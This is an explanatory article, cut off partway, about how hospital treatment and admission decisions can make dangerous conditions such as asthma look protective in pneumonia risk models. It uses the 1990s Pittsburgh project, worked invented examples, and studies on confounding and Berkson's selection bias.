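# Why hospital data can make dangerous conditions look safe, and how to catch it before a triage model is used

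## The pneumonia study and the asthma rule

Clinical prediction models estimate how likely a patient is to die or to return to hospital. Developers build them from past patients' records. Each record holds *features*, the facts the model may use (age, pulse, whether the patient has diabetes), and an *outcome*, the event the model predicts, such as death in hospital. A learning algorithm searches one part of the records, the *training data*, for the combination of features that best predicts the outcome. The developers then check the model on *test data*, records they held back from the search. One use for such models is *triage*, sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it.

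Hospital records describe patients under treatment. If doctors know that a condition is dangerous and treat it aggressively, patients who have it may die less often than average, and an algorithm working from the records alone can then count the condition as a sign of low risk. In the best-known example, a pneumonia project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s, asthma appeared to protect patients from dying. People who worked on the project later proposed that the reason was intensive care, which patients with asthma reportedly received routinely.

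### A search for patients who could stay at home

The Cost-Effective Health Care project brought together physicians from a national pneumonia study and machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's aim as lowering the cost of care by identifying patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) whom doctors could safely treat as outpatients. A physician who was unsure about sending a patient home would consult the model. Ideally, it would need only a few findings, and the physician could do the sums on paper.

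The data came from MediQual, a company that had compiled hospital records to compare death rates between hospitals after adjusting for how ill their patients were. The team selected 14,199 adults with a principal diagnosis of pneumonia who were discharged from 78 hospitals in 23 US states between July 1987 and December 1988. It left out people with AIDS or a positive HIV test and anyone who had been in hospital during the previous week. Clinical experts then chose 46 of more than 250 features (47 according to the 1995 paper), including age, vital signs, blood tests, chest X-ray findings and other illnesses, with a yes-or-no entry for asthma. None of the 46 recorded the treatment the patient later received.

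A random split put 9,847 patients in the training data and 4,352 in the test data. In the training data 1,091 patients (11.1%) died, as did 451 (10.4%) in the test data. These figures include only deaths in hospital within 60 days, and patients who were discharged or transferred counted as alive.

All of these people were inpatients, which is a problem for a project about treating people at home. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that a model built on such data can only learn to tell low from higher risk of dying *in hospital*. They therefore named its two predictions "low risk" and "high risk", and listed as a limitation the assumption that low-risk inpatients would do no worse as outpatients.

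### Risk under which care?

That assumption connects two quantities that are both called risk. *Risk under current care* is the chance of a bad outcome given the care that similar patients in the data received. It is written P(death | features), the share of patients with those features who died. *Risk under a stated treatment* is the chance of a bad outcome if the patient were given one specific course of care. For going home with oral antibiotics, it is written P(death if treated at home | features). Inpatient records supply the first quantity, but someone deciding whether to admit a patient needs the second, for both home and hospital care.

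For a young adult with mild pneumonia, the risk of death may well be similar in hospital and at home, because hospital care adds little. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) explicitly assumed that a hospital-treated patient with a very low probability of death would also have a very low probability of death at home. They made this assumption for pragmatic reasons. They thought the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They instead suggested a trial that would give the finished decision aid to some clinicians and not to others, and compare their patients' outcomes. They also planned to build further models on a second set of records, which covered both inpatients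 and outpatients, and to predict outcomes separately for each place of treatment.

So the researchers knew about the gap between the two risks, and had a plan for it, before any published mention of asthma. Their assumption fails for any group whose death rate in hospital is low because of the care they receive there.

Such a group could easily go unnoticed. The project's clinicians wanted a model whose "low risk" patients had a death rate of about 1%. Ambrosino and colleagues reached that level by setting their rule-selection program to weight a death among "low risk" patients 30 times as heavily as a survivor labelled "high risk". The resulting rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those died. That is a good result for patients treated in hospital, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,521 would have survived without being admitted.

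### How much better were the neural networks?

The choice of model for the trial later depended on weighing accuracy against readability, so the size of the accuracy gap matters. The published figures for that gap differ considerably.

In their 1997 comparison, Cooper and colleagues tried eight methods on the 14,199 patients and found hardly any difference in error rates. The methods included logistic regression, the standard statistical tool in medicine, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up; a rule learner, which produces if-then statements; and a neural network, which passes the features through layers of simple units and adjusts the connections between them until the output fits the training data. The researchers had each model label a set share of the test patients as survivors, from 10% to 60%, and counted how many of those patients had died. Across that range, the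 methods' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. When about 30% of patients were labelled as survivors, all eight error rates were below 1.5%. The researchers calculated that reliably testing the difference between logistic regression and one of the other methods would take about 450,000 patients on average.

The models did differ in size. The smallest used six features, while the neural network used all 46. One model had ten adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 600 in the network. Size mattered to the team because a small model could be written out as a paper guideline.

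*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues that looks back on the project, gives a different picture. It compares models by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The paper reports that the neural networks reached 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients.

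The smaller figure is compatible with the 1997 result, because the AUC is based on the ranking of all patients, while the earlier comparison covered only patients the models labelled as survivors. The smaller figure is hard to check, though, because the 2015 results table lists 0.843 for logistic regression on these data and has no row for a neural network.

The larger figure matches a separate study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used the second set of records. The two datasets differ in almost every way that matters here.

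| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199 | 2,287 |
| Period | 1987–88 | 1991–94 |
| Setting | 78 US hospitals, inpatients only | Five institutions in the US and Canada, inpatients and outpatients |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Death within 30 days, a severe complication, or intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock |
| Training / test patients | 9,847 / 4,352 | 1,601 / 686 |
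| Neural network against logistic regression (AUC) | About 0.02 ahead, according to Caruana and colleagues | 0.863 against 0.774 |

Even on the second dataset, the neural network's wide margin was partly due to a drop in logistic regression's score, from 0.828 with 1,200 training patients to 0.774 with all 1,601. More training data would not normally lower the score, and Cooper and colleagues suspected the procedure that selected the variables. With 1,200 patients, the network led by about 0.04. The rule learner scored 0.851 on the full training set, which was statistically indistinguishable from the network's score. The neural networks were probably the project's most accurate models, but the comparison of 0.86 to 0.77 overstates their advantage, which was small on the data about deaths in hospital.

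### "Asthma implies lower risk"

The rule learner produces a list of rules that a physician can read. Ambrosino and colleagues give two examples, neither of which would surprise a doctor: a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is low risk, and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 is high risk.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the same kind of system, run on one of the pneumonia datasets, also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Asthma is a disease of the airways and pneumonia an infection of the lungs, so nobody expects asthma to help with pneumonia. They attribute the lower risk to hospitals usually admitting these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below the average. They add that people with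 asthma are at much higher risk without hospital care. They give no figures for either claim, and don't report what share of asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how the others fared. The next section covers whether their explanation holds up.

If it does hold, the rule correctly stated an *association* between asthma and survival in these records. It would keep forecasting well as long as hospitals treated asthmatic patients the same way. But the rule does not establish *causation*, that having asthma makes a person with pneumonia safer. If a hospital used the forecast to decide who gets care, and sent asthmatic patients home because they were "lower risk", it would take away the treatment that had produced the low death rate.

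A model without rules can contain the same pattern. In logistic regression, each feature adds to or subtracts from a running total, which is the *log odds* of death. If p is the probability of death, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts the total to a probability. An average death rate of about 10%, as in the pneumonia data, corresponds to a total of about −2.2, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If asthma had a weight of −0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, a patient who would otherwise have a 10% predicted risk would have a predicted risk of about 7.6%. With a weight of +0.3, it would be about 13%. Caruana and colleagues report that the project's logistic regression did have a negative weight for asthma, and that its builders could correct this by making the weight positive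 or setting it to zero.

The asthma story is less well documented in papers from the time than its fame suggests. Asthma appears in the 1995 and 1997 papers only in the list of features. Neither paper contains an asthma rule, and nor does the main text of the 2005 paper. This absence is weak evidence against the story, because the rule learner produced so many rules that a single odd one could easily have gone unprinted. In the 1997 study it generated 738 rules, and the models the team assembled from them had between 90 and 427 each.

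The detailed account dates from 2015, some twenty years after the events. It is a participant's account, since Caruana co-wrote the 1997 and 2005 papers. He and his colleagues thank two other members of the project, Michael Fine and Gregory Cooper, for help with the pneumonia data and model, but do not identify which dataset gave rise to the rule. They also trained a new model, which shows each feature's contribution as a graph, on the 14,199 patients with the original split into training and test data, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. The association in the hospital records is therefore documented, but the accounts of the rule's discovery in the 1990s and of the routine of sending asthmatic patients to intensive care rest on recollection.

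### The decision against the neural networks

The team hoped to run a clinical trial in which a model would predict patients' risk before admission, to help doctors decide who needed a hospital bed. The neural networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate models. According to the 2015 account, the team judged them too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

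The team inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule, but nobody seems to have seen a network apply it. The networks had learned from the same records as the rule learner and were better at finding patterns, so the team reasoned that they must have picked up this one too. That inference is reasonable, though the 2015 paper reports no test of it. The asthma problem alone did not rule out using a network. Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have repaired one, such as leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data or removing the asthma feature.

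The obstacle was that the networks, being more accurate, might have learned other patterns like the asthma rule that the rule learner had missed. The team had found the asthma rule by reading the learned rules, but it had no comparable way to read a network. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home, and no one would know to check for that error.

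Reading a model helps only if the reader recognises the bad pattern. The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what doctors believe, but a list of 200 rules or a column of weights could contain a subtler error that looks plausible. Still, a readable model gives clinicians a chance to object, and using one lowered AUC by about 0.02 on the data about deaths in hospital.

The papers from the time don't record the decision, but they do contain a motive for it. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the black-box nature of neural networks was a weakness, because it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the training data. They also wanted models that could be used on paper, which rules out a network with 600 weights.

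The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, complicates this story. It presents the neural network as the best model and estimates what would happen if doctors followed its recommendations. Of the 686 test patients, the network would have sent 394 home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. Hospital admissions would have fallen from 59.2% of patients to 42.6%. Cooper and colleagues estimated the saving at almost $1.5 billion, in 1994 dollars, across the roughly 1.26 million Americans who went to an emergency department with pneumonia each year. They called the analysis preliminary and asked for experimental studies before anyone relied on it. Perhaps the researchers had rejected the networks for their trial but still thought them worth studying; the 2005 paper does not discuss this.

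Of the 394 patients the network would have sent home, 132 had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how those 132 would have done at home, and assumed they would have done equally well. They thought this assumption was tolerable because the network picked only patients at very low risk. But an asthmatic patient would also look low-risk after successful treatment. Their outcome measure offered some protection because it counted intensive care for respiratory failure as a bad result. However, a patient whom doctors moved to intensive care as a precaution, and who recovered there without complications, would have counted as a success. The records included people treated at home, but the network did not make the separate forecasts for home and hospital that the team had planned in 1997. In training, place of treatment was only one of several extra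 things to predict, never an input, so the network still estimated risk under current care.

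## How treatment makes a dangerous condition look safe

A group's risk under current care is an average over the kinds of care its members received. An effective treatment that goes mostly to one group therefore lowers that group's recorded death rate and hides its danger. This is called *masking by treatment*. It can make the group in greater danger look safer, depending on how dangerous the condition is, how unequally hospitals give out the treatment, and how well the treatment works.

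### The arithmetic of masking

Suppose a hospital treats every pneumonia patient either on an ordinary ward or in intensive care. A group's recorded risk of death is the average of its risk in the two places, weighted by how many of its patients go to each. Let r be the group's risk on the ward, p the share of its patients who go to intensive care, and e the proportion of deaths that intensive care prevents. The risk in intensive care is then r(1 − e), and:

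recorded risk = (1 − p) × r + p × r(1 − e) = r(1 − ep)

The product ep is the fraction of the group's expected deaths that intensive care prevents.

In an invented example, patients with asthma have a 16% risk of dying if treated on the ward, and other patients have an 11% risk. Doctors send 80% of the asthmatic patients to intensive care but only 10% of the others, and intensive care cuts deaths by 60%. Out of 1,000 asthmatic patients, about 51 of the 800 in intensive care die, instead of the 128 who would have died on the ward. Another 32 of the 200 ward patients die, which brings the total to 83 deaths and the recorded risk to 8.3%. Out of 1,000 other patients, about 4 of the 100 in intensive care and 99 of the 900 on the ward die, so their recorded risk is 10.3%. Asthma raises the risk of dying on the ward by almost half, but an algorithm that is given data on asthma and not on where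 patients were treated will learn that asthma lowers the risk by about a fifth.

To find out when such a reversal happens, write r₁ and p₁ for the asthmatic patients and r₀ and p₀ for the others. Asthma looks protective if r₁(1 − ep₁) is smaller than r₀(1 − ep₀), or equivalently if:

r₁/r₀ < (1 − ep₀)/(1 − ep₁)

The left side measures how much more dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients on the ward. The right side measures how much more the asthmatic group gains from intensive care. In the example the left side is 1.45 and the right side 1.81, so the comparison reverses. Solving for e gives the smallest treatment effect that would do it:

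e > (r₁ − r₀)/(r₁p₁ − r₀p₀) = 0.05/0.117 ≈ 0.43

With these ward risks and shares, intensive care has to prevent about 43% of deaths before asthma starts to look protective.

The formula assumes that, within each group, the patients sent to intensive care are no sicker than those who stay on the ward, but in practice doctors send the sickest. We can account for this by replacing p with q, the share of the group's expected deaths that would occur among the patients sent to intensive care. If the 10% of non-asthmatic patients in intensive care are the sickest tenth and would account for 40% of their group's expected deaths, the group's recorded risk drops from 10.3% to 8.4%, almost the same as the asthmatic patients' 8.3%. Intensive care must then prevent about 60% of deaths to produce a reversal. Masking is therefore strongest when one group gets the treatment routinely and the others seldom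 get it even when very ill.

Treatments other than intensive care can also have this effect. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a slower version in QRISK3, a model that British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. QRISK3 predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers ignored any statins that people began taking during those years. Some people may therefore look low-risk because similar people later started a statin, and their risk without one could be higher.

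### Was intensive care effective enough?

The popular explanation of the asthma rule is right only if intensive care saves a large share of the patients who receive it. That share is hard to measure because patients in intensive care are usually sicker before they get there. In *Association of intensive care unit admission with mortality among older patients*, Valley and colleagues (2015) used where patients lived to address this problem. They studied 1,112,394 patients over 64 with Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, who were admitted to 2,988 US hospitals with pneumonia between 2010 and 2012. Of these patients, 30% went to intensive care.

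The method relies on an *instrumental variable*, something that affects which treatment people get but has no other connection to how they fare. In this case, the variable was the extra distance a patient had to travel to reach a hospital that used intensive care heavily. Among patients whose extra distance was below the median of 3.3 miles, 36% went to intensive care, compared with 23% of those who lived farther away. Admission therefore appeared to depend only on address for 13% of patients. If the near and far groups were equally ill on average, any difference in their death rates must come from the extra intensive care. In its simplest form, the method divides the difference in death rates by the 13-point difference in admissions, so a small difference in death rates between the groups can correspond to a sizeable effect on the patients whose admission depended on their address.

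For those patients, Valley and colleagues estimated a 30-day death rate of 14.8% in intensive care and 20.5% on a general ward, a reduction of 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 10.6). Dividing the reduction and the ends of its interval by the ward rate suggests that intensive care prevented about 28% of deaths, with a rough range of 4% to 52%. The table applies these values to the invented example, again assuming that 80% of asthmatic patients and 10% of the others go to intensive care.

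| Deaths prevented by intensive care | Recorded risk with asthma (ward risk 16%) | Recorded risk without asthma (ward risk 11%) | Highest r₁/r₀ that masking could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (low end of the range) | 15.5% | 11.0% | 1.03 |
| 28% (central estimate) | 12.4% | 10.7% | 1.25 |
| 43% (reversal point) | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.46 |
| 52% (high end of the range) | 9.3% | 10.4% | 1.62 |
| 60% (original example) | 8.3% | 10.3% | 1.81 |

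If intensive care prevents 28% of deaths, the central estimate, it shrinks the gap between the groups from five percentage points to less than two, but asthma still looks dangerous. Even if every asthmatic patient and nobody else went to intensive care, a reduction of that size could hide an excess ward risk of at most 39%. The range around the estimate extends beyond 43%, though, so the study doesn't settle whether the explanation is right.

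The comparison is also rough. The estimate applies to older patients whose doctors could have decided either way, and who were treated some twenty years after the pneumonia project's patients. Asthmatic patients routinely sent to intensive care in 1987 may have gained more or less from it. Hospitals that use intensive care heavily may also differ in other ways that affect survival, and the estimate would then include the effect of those differences. When critics asked how widely the result applied, Valley, Ryan and Cooke (2016), in *Intensive Care Unit Admission and Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries With Pneumonia*, agreed that distance might not be a valid instrument for people in Medicare Advantage, a separate branch of the programme, but defended it for the patients they had studied.

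Intensive care may do more for sicker patients. *Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients* compared intensive care with high-dependency units, which offer a level of care between intensive care and the ward, in almost 15,000 people with pneumonia in Japan. The 30-day in-hospital death rate was 7.2 percentage points lower with intensive care when similar patients were matched, and 10.1 points lower in an analysis using an instrumental variable based on distance. But someone who goes to intensive care only because of a history of asthma is probably much less ill than these patients, who were all on ventilators.

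The explanation becomes more plausible if asthma adds little to the danger on a ward. With a ward risk of 13% instead of 16%, the asthmatic patients' recorded risk at the central estimate would be 10.1%, below the others' 10.7%. This is consistent with Caruana and colleagues' claim that asthmatic patients are at much higher risk *without hospital care*, which concerns patients at home. Even an ordinary ward has oxygen, drugs to open the airways and staff who notice when a patient gets worse. Asthma could therefore be far more dangerous than average at home but only slightly more dangerous on the ward, in which case a modest benefit from intensive care would be enough to reverse the comparison in the records.

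### Other reasons asthmatic patients might survive

Several other causes would produce the same rule, with different implications for triage. If asthmatic patients do well because their regular inhalers protect them, that protection continues at home, but if the reason is that they reach hospital early, turning them away removes the benefit.

It is also unclear how general the survival advantage is. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, which pooled seven studies of 10,136 patients with COVID-19, found that the odds of dying in hospital for patients with asthma were 0.87 times those for patients without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 1.10, so the data are consistent with a moderate advantage, no advantage, or a slight disadvantage. For pneumonia in general, *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*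 (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) found similar outcomes with and without asthma, but only 139 of its 4,079 patients had asthma. If about 10% of those 139 had died, that would be 14 deaths, too few to detect a moderate difference.

In that cohort, Terraneo and colleagues report a mean age of 57 for asthmatic patients and 66 for the rest. Since older people die of pneumonia more often, this gap could make asthma appear to lower the risk of death in a rule that compares asthmatic patients with pneumonia patients in general. It doesn't readily explain why asthma also lowered the predicted risk in the 2015 model, because that model has a separate curve for age.

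Earlier treatment has better support, at least for influenza. *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,520 patients from 75 British hospitals during the 2009 pandemic. Of the patients with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others. Yet patients with asthma were more likely to need oxygen on arrival (36.4% against 26%), and pneumonia was about equally common in the two groups. Myles and colleagues attributed the better outcomes to patients with asthma coming to hospital earlier and to many of them already using inhaled corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation in the airways.

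These results don't fit well with the popular explanation. Myles and colleagues counted admission to intensive care as a bad outcome, so routinely admitting asthmatic patients would have raised that group's rate of bad outcomes, but the rate was lower. British hospitals in 2009 may have worked differently from American ones in 1987, and influenza is a different disease from pneumonia. Still, asthmatic patients can do better than others without any special access to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues found that their 2015 model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and suspected that such patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

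The evidence on inhaled steroids is mixed. *Asthma Blunted Worst H1N1 Outcomes*, an MDedge news report on the British influenza cohort, says that patients without asthma who took inhaled steroids for other conditions got no protection, so the drugs could not fully explain why patients with asthma did better. Terraneo and colleagues found that regular use made no difference to asthmatic patients with pneumonia. In *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases*, Almirall, Bolíbar and colleagues (2013) likewise found no association between inhaled steroids and early pneumonia outcomes (intensive care, time to recovery or death). Steroids may have helped in influenza, but they are a weak explanation for an advantage in pneumonia generally.

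Asthmatic patients in hospital might also have milder pneumonia than other patients. *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids* followed 7,284 people. Between 2000 and 2010, 26 of the 587 with asthma (4.4%) went into hospital with pneumonia, compared with 93 of the other 6,697 (1.4%). Asthma may make people more prone to pneumonia, or doctors may admit asthmatic patients with infections they would treat at home in someone else. The next section explains how such admissions can produce a reversal even if treatment has no effect. Some of the cases recorded as pneumonia may also have been asthma attacks, which cause coughing and breathlessness too and often respond well to treatment. None of these studies tested that possibility.

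Doctors could also have a lower threshold for admitting asthmatic patients to intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Access to intensive care cannot explain the difference, because every patient had it. But if doctors admitted asthmatic patients at an earlier stage of illness, those patients would tend to do better.

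More intensive care doesn't always make a dangerous condition look safe. *COPD is associated with increased mortality in patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (2006) reported on 744 patients, 215 of whom had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. The patients with COPD went to intensive care more often than the others but still died more often. They were also more severely ill on arrival, so any benefit from the extra care did not make up for the extra danger.

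The danger of asthma in untreated pneumonia is also hard to measure. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* found a death rate 56% higher among people with both asthma and pneumonia than among people without asthma. It did not compare them with other pneumonia patients, so much of the increase could come from the pneumonia.

Intensive care may well have contributed to the asthma rule, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause. A proper test would need the intensive-care figures missing from the 2015 account and a measure of how ill the patients were on arrival.

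### When the treatment itself looks harmful

Doctors treat the sickest patients first, which can also make a treatment look useless or harmful. This error is called *confounding by indication*. It occurs in the version of the invented example where doctors send the sickest tenth of the non-asthmatic patients to intensive care. Of those 100 patients, 44 would have died on the ward, but only about 18 die in intensive care. Of the other 900, who stay on the ward, 66 die, or about 7%. Anyone who compares 18% with 7% might conclude that intensive care is dangerous, although it prevented 60% of the deaths expected among the patients sent there. The unadjusted Medicare data show the same pattern, with patients in intensive care dying more often than patients on the ward.

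A similar problem arises with medication. *Bayesian additive regression trees for evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* (Xia, Sadatsafavi and colleagues, 2026) used British health records to study azithromycin, an antibiotic that some patients with COPD take to prevent flare-ups. All 260,023 patients had recently had their first flare-up since diagnosis, but only 440 started azithromycin within the next 30 days. Over 60 days of follow-up, 15.9% of those 440 had another flare-up or died, compared with 13.8% of the rest.

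The treated patients were in worse health. For example, 10.2% had bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways that makes infections more likely, compared with 1.3% of the untreated patients. They also had higher rates of heart failure and earlier chest infections. Xia and colleagues first adjusted for the features that an existing risk calculator uses, such as age, smoking and lung function, and azithromycin still looked harmful. When they also adjusted for other illnesses, other medications, social deprivation and the date of the flare-up, the apparent harm became an average benefit of about one percentage point.

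That reversal fits confounding by indication, but the data are limited. Of the 440 treated patients, 70 had a bad outcome. About 61 would have if they had done as well as the untreated patients, and chance alone could account for the extra nine. All 440 were also taking some other medication, while only about half of the untreated patients were. The records contain no treated patients comparable to the other half, so the estimate depends on the statistical model's extrapolation.

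Clinical trials give an independent reason to expect a benefit. In one trial, daily azithromycin lowered the rate of flare-ups by 27%. Xia and colleagues checked a prediction tool based on that trial and found that it predicted an average benefit of 3.5 points, more than three times their own estimate. They suggest the gap arose partly because patients in the trials took the drug for a year, while many patients in ordinary care may have stopped or switched treatment.

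Adjustment can also turn an apparent benefit into apparent harm. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* examined 8,201 people whom doctors had accepted or refused for intensive care. Those accepted had 26% lower odds of dying in hospital in the raw data, but 25% higher odds after adjustment for 35 characteristics. Some confounding may remain even after adjustment for this many characteristics, because doctors also act on things they notice at the bedside and never write down.

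A prediction model that includes treatment among its features can repeat the error for individual patients. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model predicts a five-year risk of 11% for a hypothetical woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. Stopping the drug would not make her safer; the predictions probably differ because people on this medication had high blood pressure in the past, and the model does not include that history.

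### Treatment on the path from asthma to death

Discussions of the asthma case often call treatment a confounder too. That is a mistake if the question is how asthma affects survival. A *confounder* influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. Past high blood pressure is a confounder in the New Zealand example, because it leads doctors to prescribe the drug and also raises the risk of heart disease. Intensive care, however, doesn't give anyone asthma. On the popular explanation, asthma leads doctors to choose intensive care, and intensive care then changes the patient's chance of dying:

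asthma → intensive care → death

A variable on the path from cause to outcome is a *mediator*. Van Geloven and colleagues treat the blood-pressure example as confounding, but the asthma case as an example of what happens when developers ignore treatment. Whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder depends on the question. If researchers want to know whether intensive care saves lives, asthma can be a confounder, because it affects both who receives intensive care and how likely they are to die.

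Researchers can reduce confounding by measuring the common causes and adjusting for them, as Xia and colleagues did, but recording age or blood pressure more precisely would not remove masking by treatment. If the popular explanation is right, asthma really did improve a patient's chances in those hospitals, because it led to better care.

Adding the place of treatment to the model may not fix the problem if doctors use severity to decide which asthmatic patients go to intensive care. In the original invented example, doctors ignore severity, so comparing only ward patients recovers the true risks of 16% and 11%. But if they keep only the mildest fifth of asthmatic patients on the ward, and those patients have a risk of 8%, asthma looks protective again. Severity is a confounder here because it affects both where patients go and whether they die. A later section covers methods that try to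 deal with this.

A model can also make a condition look safer than it is by adjusting for the condition's other consequences. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of more than 17 million British adults in which current smokers appeared less likely to die of COVID-19. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it probably attributed some of the harm from smoking to those diseases. The study's researchers had warned against interpreting the result as cause and effect, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, it almost led France to exclude smokers from its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

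Something similar may have happened with asthma. The 2015 pneumonia model included wheezing, breathing rate and blood oxygen alongside asthma, and asthma can affect all three. The model's asthma term then reflects only the danger those features miss. The smaller that remaining danger is, the smaller the benefit from intensive care needed to make asthma appear to protect patients.

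## How admission decisions distort what hospital data show

Effective treatment can mask the danger of asthma, but admission decisions can make asthma look protective in hospital records even if no treatment works. If doctors admit asthmatic patients whose pneumonia would be too mild to admit anyone else, asthmatic inpatients will die less often because a smaller share of them are very ill. This is a form of *selection bias*, a distorted association that arises because entry into the data depends on both patients' features and how ill they are.

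Hill (1937) warned of the same problem in comparisons over time. Hospitals calculate a disease's death rate from the patients they admit, and the kind of patient may change from one year to the next. One of his examples was a falling death rate from appendicitis in a group of American hospitals. A hospital that starts admitting milder cases will record a lower death rate even if its surgeons have not improved.

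### A lower threshold for asthma

In an invented example, 1,000 people with asthma and 1,000 without it catch pneumonia. Both groups have the same mix of mild and severe cases, and asthma raises the risk of death at each level of severity. Hospital care doesn't change anyone's risk of death. The groups differ in how readily doctors admit mild cases.

| | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
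| Risk of death, mild cases | 2% | 3% |
| Risk of death, severe cases | 20% | 24% |
| Mild cases admitted | 140 of 700 (20%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |
| Severe cases admitted | 270 of 300 (90%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Death rate among inpatients | 13.9% (about 57 of 410) | 10.1% (about 85 of 845) |
| Death rate among all 1,000 cases | 7.4% | 9.3% |

Asthma raises the overall risk of death by about a quarter, yet asthmatic inpatients die less often than other inpatients. Only 34% of the asthmatic inpatients have severe pneumonia, compared with 66% of the others. The hospital's records are accurate, but they leave out 560 patients with mild pneumonia and no asthma, nearly all of whom recovered at home.

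A smaller difference in admission thresholds can also reverse the comparison. If hospitals still admit 95% of severe asthmatic cases, the reversal happens once they admit more than about 38% of mild asthmatic cases, compared with 20% of mild cases among other patients.

A model trained on these inpatients would predict risk well for later inpatients, as long as doctors' admission habits stayed the same. If a hospital used it on everyone who arrived with pneumonia, the model would predict a 10.1% risk for people with asthma, whose true average is 9.3%, and a 13.9% risk for the others, whose true average is 7.4%. Most of the error is in the group without asthma, because the training data include few of that group's mild cases. A hospital that gave its beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk would then put asthmatic patients behind people who were in less danger.

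The reversal fades as the model gets better measures of severity. Suppose its inputs also include a test that classifies each patient as mild or severe, with errors equally common in both directions. The table shows the death rates the model would learn from inpatients with each test result.

| Patients the test classifies correctly | Test result mild: without / with asthma | Test result severe: without / with asthma |
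|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9% / 5.4% | 17.9% / 17.1% |
| 90% | 5.2% / 4.1% | 19.0% / 20.2% |
| 95% | 3.7% / 3.5% | 19.5% / 22.0% |
| 100% | 2.0% / 3.0% | 20.0% / 24.0% |

With an 80% accurate test, asthma still looks protective among both patients with a mild result and those with a severe result. With a 90% accurate test, asthma looks harmful among patients with a severe result but still somewhat protective among those with a mild result. This is because the mild group includes severe cases the test missed, and these make up a larger share of the patients without asthma than of those with it. The misleading association disappears completely only when the test is close to perfect.

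This counts somewhat against selection as the whole explanation of the original asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues' 2015 model included vital signs, blood tests and X-ray findings, and asthma still lowered the predicted risk. If selection was responsible, those features must have missed much of what made some patients sicker than others.

### Berkson's argument and colliders

Berkson (1946) made the general version of this argument in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. He considered research that uses hospital records to find out whether one disease makes another more likely, with cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) and diabetes as his example. He showed that two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients, because each disease can lead to admission.

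In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 10% have diabetes and 5% have cholecystitis, and neither disease affects the chance of having the other. Over a year, diabetes sends 10% of those who have it to hospital, cholecystitis sends 50%, and other causes send 5% of everyone, all independently. Among hospital patients, 17% of the roughly 166 with diabetes have cholecystitis, compared with 36% of the 664 without diabetes. Diabetes appears to protect people from gallbladder disease only because patients without diabetes must have come to hospital for something else, which was often cholecystitis.

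In current terminology, hospital admission is a *collider*, a variable that two others both influence. "Conditioning" on a collider means looking only at people with one value of it, such as those in hospital. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argues that many apparently different biases share this structure, in which researchers condition on a common effect of two variables. One is the suspected cause or something that leads to it, and the other is the outcome or something that leads to it. In the pneumonia example, the two variables are asthma and severity:

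asthma → admission ← severity → death

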